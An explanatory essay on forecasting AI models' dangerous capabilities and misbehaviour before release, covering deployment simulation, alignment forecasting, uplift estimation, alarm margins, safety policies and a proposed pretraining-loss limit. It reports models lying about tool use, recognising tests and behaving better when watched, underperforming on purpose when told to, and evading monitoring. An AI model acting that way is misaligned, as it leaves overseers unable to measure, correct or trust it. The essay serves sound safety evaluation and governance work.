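OpenAI researchers tested in unusual detail whether a model's behaviour can be forecast before its release (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They took real conversations with an older model, removed the last answer and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. The researchers froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before examining the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

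The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that each behaviour's rate would stay the same as in the previous model. Many rates had barely changed, so that assumption was hard to beat. The forecasts were closer than the assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours. They did better on the behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, where they were closer for eight out of 11.

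OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across several releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 92% of the larger changes in forbidden content, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. The simulation's median error was a factor of 1.5.

The researchers made a far larger error in forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 times per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of this error appears to have come from differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimated that without those differences, every forecast would have been within a factor of about 2.5 of the real rate. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so it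 can't replace deliberate searches for rare, severe dangers.

### Predicting misbehaviour from the training data

In *Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues tried to predict harmful changes before training begins. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as flattering business advice, can make it misbehave more widely. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions, each asking whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase one kind of misbehaviour. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. They held back the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test.

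Leading AI models forecast poorly when asked directly. Given one case in which the misbehaviour increased and one in which it didn't, the best of them gave the first case a higher probability about 65% of the time. Models forecasting their own behaviour did slightly worse than guessing.

A more structured method was right about 80% of the time. One AI model read a sample of the training data and reported harmful patterns, and another scored how consistently and how broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula combined these scores with how often the model being trained already misbehaved and how often that kind of misbehaviour had emerged in other training runs, and the breadth score mattered most.

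Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases. The structured method's average squared error was 0.134, compared with 0.172 for a forecaster who always answered 22%. The method was about 70% accurate on a set split evenly between cases where misbehaviour increased and cases where it didn't. If it is equally accurate on both kinds, then in every 1,000 test cases it would catch 154 of the 220 increases and give 234 false alarms.

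The researchers measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions and trained on only 1,000 examples at a time. Using the forecasts to remove suspect training data often reduced misbehaviour on these questions, but it was unclear whether it helped in open-ended conversations. They suggest extending the method to pretraining and reinforcement learning, where it has not yet been tested.

### Can public benchmarks predict how much a model helps an attacker?

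Scores on biology questions don't directly measure whether a novice with a model can do more harm than a novice without one. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define uplift as the performance of people using a model divided by the performance of people with ordinary tools such as web search. An uplift of 5 means that people perform five times as well. Measuring it takes trials that can last months, so they propose estimating it from public benchmark scores:

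uplift = *β*₁ × first benchmark + *β*₂ × second benchmark + …

A developer would estimate the constants from trials of older models, apply the formula to a new model, and run another trial if the forecast uplift was high. Vaccaro and colleagues did not test this proposal.

The main obstacle is a lack of data, because the existing trials are few, use different tasks and often have too few participants. A formula fitted to results from five models and five benchmarks would usually fit perfectly and still be useless for a sixth model. UK AISI found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet, but such a result is a single data point. The odds ratio also becomes infinite if people can't do the task at all without the model, which is the most worrying case.

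For ethical reasons, researchers have to use safe substitutes for dangerous tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest relying on a substitute only if it accounts for more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks. That threshold corresponds to a correlation of only 0.5, and a substitute that met it would still be untested against the real dangerous task.

### When tests understate the danger

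Tests of dangerous capabilities have errors that usually make models look safer than they are, and asking more questions of the same kind doesn't reduce these errors. The tests also have ordinary measurement error, which is as likely to raise a score as to lower it and shrinks as more questions are asked.

Weak elicitation can make a model seem less dangerous than it is. UK AISI found that the newest model with basic software often scored below the previous generation's best agent on SWE-bench. A developer who compared the two would have concluded that the danger had fallen. The institute says its own results may generally underestimate what models can do.

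Models can also recognise tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model labelled almost 100% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the result will understate how often it misbehaves in real use.

This error can grow as models become more capable. In the invented figures below, stronger models misbehave more often, but they also recognise more tests and always behave well in the tests they recognise. The measured rate of misbehaviour is therefore the true rate multiplied by the share of tests the model doesn't recognise.

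| Model | True rate of misbehaviour | Tests recognised | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Medium | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Strong | 40% | 90% | 4% |

The strongest model looks safest, and correcting the scores for reliability wouldn't fix this, because the usual formula assumes that errors are unrelated to true scores. Repeating the test wouldn't help either, because the results would be consistent and make the test look reliable.

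A model that recognises a test won't necessarily change its behaviour, and the evidence that recognition distorts results is stronger for tests of misbehaviour than for tests of ability. A model would have to do badly on purpose to hide an ability. UK AISI found that some models could do this when told to, but it had seen no evidence of models released up to October 2025 doing so spontaneously. Models are less likely to recognise realistic simulations as tests, but these are built from ordinary conversations, which may give a model no chance to show a rare and dangerous skill.

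### How few forecasts have faced a real test

Forecasts are easiest to judge when forecasters commit to them before knowing the outcome. The comparisons above include only a few such forecasts: the 2025 agent forecasts, the surveys and scenarios from the same period, and the 20 rates OpenAI forecast for a single model. Jones's and Chen's teams tested their methods on held-out data, which is useful but easier than predicting a future model.

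Only the three questions about OpenAI's danger levels asked whether a capability threshold would be crossed, and people used general trends to answer them. No developer appears to have published a forecast of a dangerous capability from an early checkpoint and later scored it against the finished model. Even if a developer did this three times and was right each time, the method's true failure rate could still be as high as 63%.

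## How should an early result be used to raise an alarm or set a limit?

A developer has to decide whether to pause a run, tighten security or order more tests long before it can measure how often its forecasts fail. It can allow for error by raising the alarm when a forecast comes within a set margin of the capability threshold. The right margin depends on the size of past errors and on how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm.

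### How far below the threshold?

Suppose a developer's forecasts are right on average, their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the capability threshold is 50. About 5% of forecasts will be too low by more than 1.645 standard deviations, or about 10 points. An alarm that goes off at a forecast of 40 or higher will therefore miss about 5% of the models that finish at exactly 50. It will also go off for many models that never reach 50.

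| Model's final score | Chance that an alarm at 40 goes off |
|---|---|
| 30 | 5% |
| 40 | 50% |
| 45 | 80% |
| 50 | 95% |
| 55 | 99% |

The developer has to estimate the 6 points from its own past forecasts, and it may have only a handful. If *n* past errors have a standard deviation of *s*, the margin that keeps the miss rate at 5% is:

margin = *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

Here *t* replaces 1.645 and grows as *n* shrinks, because the average and spread of the errors are hard to estimate from only a few. The margin rises from 10 points to 14 with five past forecasts, and to 20 with three.

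A margin for random error gives little protection against an error that every forecast shares. In the opening example, which is invented, the forecasts for the five models were 15 points too low on average. An alarm set at a forecast of 40 would have caught model E, whose forecast was 41, but missed C and D, which also went on to score above 50.

The calculation also fails for an ability that some runs acquire and others don't. In the earlier example, where 30% of runs score 90 and the rest score zero, the average of 27 wouldn't set off an alarm at 40. The developer should instead base the alarm on the probability of crossing the threshold.

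A developer that relies on current test scores instead of forecasts needs to set its alarm lower to leave room for growth. Suppose a model gains 3 points a week, the developer tests it every two weeks, and a close examination takes another two weeks. If the model scores just below the alarm on one test, it could gain 12 points by the time the next test triggers an examination and that examination ends. Adding 10 points for measurement error puts the alarm 22 points below the limit, at 28.

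### Choosing between misses and false alarms

The 5% miss rate in these examples is arbitrary. A better way to choose a margin is to compare the harm from a false alarm, *F*, with the harm from a miss, *M*. The developer should raise the alarm whenever the probability of danger exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, an alarm is justified when the chance of reaching the threshold is at least 1/51, or about 2%. When final scores vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of 6, a forecast 12 points below the threshold gives about that chance. If a miss is a thousand times as bad, an alarm is justified even when the forecast is almost 19 points below the threshold. This assumes that the developer knows nothing else about the final score.

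A false alarm that triggers a few extra days of automated tests is much less expensive than one that halts a large training run, so it makes sense to set a lower forecast threshold for testing than for halting. If the only alarm always halted training, false alarms would be so expensive that the developer would be tempted to set its threshold too high.

### How many alarms are real?

Suppose 5% of checkpoints will become dangerous models, and a test flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 checkpoints, 50 will become dangerous, and the test flags 45 of them. It also raises false alarms on 95 of the other 950, so only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about a third, are correct.

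The proportion depends heavily on the base rate:

| Checkpoints on course to become dangerous | Share of alarms that are real | Share of silent results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 79% | 4.5% |

The test is useful even though most of its alarms are false, because an alarm raises the probability of danger from 5% to 32%, which easily justifies a closer look. But engineers who have investigated several false alarms may start to ignore new ones. The absence of an alarm also becomes less reassuring as models approach the threshold and the base rate rises. Nobody knows the base rate for an ability that no model has yet shown.

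A second test can separate the real alarms from the false ones. If it is as accurate as the first and their errors are unrelated, about 40 of the 50 remaining alarms will be real, but the two tests together will miss about ten dangerous checkpoints instead of five. If the tests share a fault, such as weak elicitation, the second adds much less.

Testing one run repeatedly also produces more false alarms. If a harmless model has a 10% chance of setting off the alarm at each of ten checkpoints, and the errors are independent, it has a 65% chance of doing so at least once. Real errors at neighbouring checkpoints tend to be similar, so the true figure would be lower.

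### When a weak predictor is worth using

The psychologists H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables in 1939 that show how much a test improves hiring. To use them, an employer needs the test's predictive validity, the base rate of good employees among applicants and the share of applicants it will hire. If half of all applicants would do the job well, hiring the top tenth on a test with a validity of only 0.30 raises the share of good employees from 50% under random hiring to 71%. The revised validity figure for ability tests is close to that, at 0.31.

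The same mathematics can help a developer that has too many checkpoints to examine closely. Suppose it has 1,000 checkpoints and model variants, of which 50 are dangerous, and it can closely examine only 200. It uses a quick early test to choose which ones.

| Correlation between the early test and the danger | Dangerous models among the 200 examined | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 |
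| 0.3 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 21 |
| 0.7 | 39 | 11 |

A weak test with a correlation of 0.3 doubles the number of dangerous models the developer finds. But declaring the other 800 models safe would be reckless, because they include 30 of the 50 dangerous ones. A developer can therefore use such a test to choose which models to examine first, but the correlation is far too low to justify leaving the rest unexamined.

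A large share of an early test's alarms may be real simply because its alarm level is very high. With a correlation of 0.5, about 15% of the 200 highest scorers are dangerous, compared with 24% of the 50 highest. But a developer who examines only those 50 finds 12 dangerous models and misses 38.

The tables assume that both measures are normally distributed and linearly related. Early scores near zero break that assumption, as they did for Thorndike's correction.

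### What the companies' policies require

By December 2025, 12 companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, nine covered the timing or frequency of tests, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Companies revise these policies often, so the counts apply only to the versions in force at that time.

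Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels. A model with a High capability needs security controls during development and safeguards before release. A model with a Critical capability, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. OpenAI therefore can't meet this requirement if it tests only the finished model.

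Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold since the last assessment, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Effective compute counts gains in training efficiency as extra computation. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses alert thresholds, which are meant to flag a model that could reach a critical level before the next round of tests. A margin should provide this kind of warning, but the framework doesn't specify how large that margin should be.

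A fourfold interval may be too wide for some abilities. In the fine-tuning experiments by Snell and colleagues, two of the four warnings came at about half the compute at which the ability appeared. Even a developer using their method at fourfold intervals could find no sign of such an ability at one test and have a model with that ability by the next.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, also uses fourfold effective compute and six months, and it requires forecasting. The developer first runs inexpensive benchmarks and fits scaling laws to estimate how much compute its models would need to pass set scores. It reports these estimates to an outside auditor every three to six months. Once a model passes the scores, the developer must write a safety case before each further increase in training, using test results, scaling laws and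 records of the model's behaviour to argue that the next stage won't take the model past a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards. A third party must approve the safety case, and training must stop at the point it allows.

Under the template, the developer also publishes two sets of scores. If a model scores below the early-warning set, the developer is confident that it lacks the dangerous capability. The higher set is the developer's best estimate of how a model with that capability would score. The distance between the two is in effect a safety margin, but the template leaves the scores blank, and the document never includes the further discussion of the margin mentioned in a footnote. METR presents many of the details as placeholders, so these omissions are understandable, but a company would need a record of its own forecast errors to justify the scores it fills in.

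The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence that starts with tests that need few resources and moves to more demanding ones when necessary. Developers may run part of a benchmark first and the rest if the score is close to a level of concern. If comparing the new model with an older, safe one doesn't show whether the new one is safe, they can test whether it removes a "bottleneck", such as a lack of laboratory skill, that experts think holds attackers back. If no bottleneck remains, they can simulate a large part of an attack.

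For warnings during training, the Forum suggests measuring perplexity on scientific or technical text, which can improve before a model can take ordinary benchmarks. It also warns that a model may gain a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, while looking less capable on traditional tests. A safety margin on those tests, however wide, would not detect the new ability.

### What the European code asks for

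Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the passages METR quotes, the code asks companies to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. This leaves the company at least one tier to forecast.

The code also calls for companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. They must also set trigger points in advance, such as an amount of training compute or a stage of development. When a model reaches one before training ends, they must run evaluations that are lighter than the full assessment and can be automated.

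The code requires companies to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must reflect the uncertainty of their tests and safeguards. It sets no minimum margin and gives no method for calculating one. A company could choose 2 points or 20, and a regulator would need that company's past errors to tell which was reasonable.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. If developers included their early forecasts, outsiders could compare them with later results.

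### The proposal to limit pretraining loss

These policies let each company choose its own measurements. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Davidmanheim quotes him arguing that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress on compression, so a measure based on perplexity could track general intelligence no matter how much AI has automated the research.

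He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a milestone is developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects that as loss falls, these monitors will become less reliable and models will recognise tests more often. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and to challenge one another's safety cases before anyone uses the models.

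Thezvi reports that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman backed the idea and that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. Several OpenAI employees replied to critics that the company had not made a specific proposal.

The main advantage of loss is that a developer can often forecast it before spending most of the money. Bu's team predicted a model's loss curve to within 0.5%. At a limit of 0.70, an error of that size would be 0.0035, or about eight days of progress at the recent rate of 0.156 a year that Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham estimated for OpenAI. If frontier runs are as predictable, a company could check whether a planned run would break the limit with only a small margin for error. A limit on a capability score would need a much larger margin.

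Pachocki concedes four problems with limiting pretraining loss, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), an article for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Losses are hard to compare between companies and are detached from the evaluations people act on. The measure also leaves out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows the floor below which loss can't fall.

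The problem of comparing losses across companies' models looks solvable. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 1,000, but one company's tokenizer splits it into 1,250 tokens and the other's into 1,600. Their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625, on opposite sides of a limit of 0.70. Dividing the total error by the passage's length in bytes gives both models the same loss per byte. Davidmanheim points out that without such a correction, Anthropic's models would look closer to the limit than OpenAI's. Larsen and colleagues think that a reasonable third party could fairly easily make a shared test set.

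Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to tell how long it would take to reach a limit. Suppose each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the loss above the floor by 0.6, as in the earlier example. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 11 times the compute if the floor is 0.5, but about 69 times if it is 0.6. Larsen and colleagues aren't very concerned about the unknown floor or the detachment from evaluations, because these affect when to apply a limit, and they think AI development should slow down now.

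### Kaplan's objections and alternative

Kaplan welcomed the publication of OpenAI's data but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly because it does not account for reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 had the higher capability score. According to Faisal, Kaplan thinks loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. If he is right, a low loss is a good reason to raise an alarm, but a high loss does not rule out strong abilities.

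Ivanov used his estimate of progress at a fixed loss to work out how much a cap on loss could slow AI development. If his result for open-weight models applied to the frontier, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, so a capability that would have arrived in one year could take up to about two. That would be a substantial delay, but he is unsure whether the result would hold once post-training and longer reasoning were the only ways to improve models.

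凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports Kaplan's concern that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models whose behaviour departs from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks and scoring systems its models practise with, and says there is evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents. This supports his view that reinforcement learning carries its own risks, but it doesn't show that a limit on loss would raise the total risk, because the limit would also restrict how capable the base models become.

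His remaining objection is that companies could easily raise a model's measured loss without making the model weaker. For example, a developer could make a model reserve 10% of its probability for tokens that never appear in the test text. Every real token would then get nine-tenths of its former probability, which would raise the loss by −log(0.9), or 0.105. A model's loss would go from 0.70 to 0.805, but the model would still rank every real answer in the same order, and the developer could undo the change at any time.

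Kaplan would keep tracking loss and add three other measurements:

- the finished model's overall ability, on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the model's ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

According to Faisal, he also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and check the results for models the public can't use. Kaplan links these measurements to a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set period after training an internal model that advances the frontier before using it to develop more powerful AI. The delay would give evaluators time to examine the finished model, and loss limits don't guarantee them that time.

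Kaplan's measurements are more directly related to the dangers than loss is, but most of them come later. A developer can measure overall ability only after post-training, though post-training a checkpoint gives an earlier estimate. The tests of evasion also depend on good elicitation, and a model that recognises them may hide what it can do. Loss is therefore more useful for deciding when to begin close testing, and Kaplan's measurements are more useful for deciding whether to continue training, so a developer has reason to use both.

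### Could a limit on loss work?

Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version of the proposal, in which companies agree not to train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They concluded that it would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing AI development.

Larsen and colleagues take seriously the risk that a company would game a measure based on loss. A model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have more trouble if a company changed its tokenizer, trained on data that happened to worsen the loss, or replaced next-token prediction with another training objective, since each change might have an honest purpose. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code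 and data, and briefly train the model further to reveal any abilities the company had hidden. Davidmanheim considers loss harder to game than most other plausible measures, though he agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy.

They also worry that ability could jump when a limit ends. During the limit, companies would keep discovering better training methods but couldn't use them in a stronger base model. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a company could train a model with nine times the effective compute on the same chips after a two-year limit, and ability might jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. Someone could also steal the unused methods and apply them at once.

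Larsen and colleagues call this stored-up progress an overhang, and point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates one. A temporary limit does net harm only if the faster progress afterward outweighs the time gained. Developers might also raise the limit gradually, or never lift it. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, objects that a limit on finished models leaves AI research running, and prefers caps on computing power. Such caps can create an overhang too, since a company could later return the spare chips to AI development.

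Progress after pretraining may be the proposal's greater weakness. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone could plausibly turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit. They still favour the proposal as a first standard that companies could extend. They would most like to add a limit on research into better pretraining methods, to shrink the overhang. They also want a reasonable third party to judge whether companies have complied, and Pachocki did not say who that should be.
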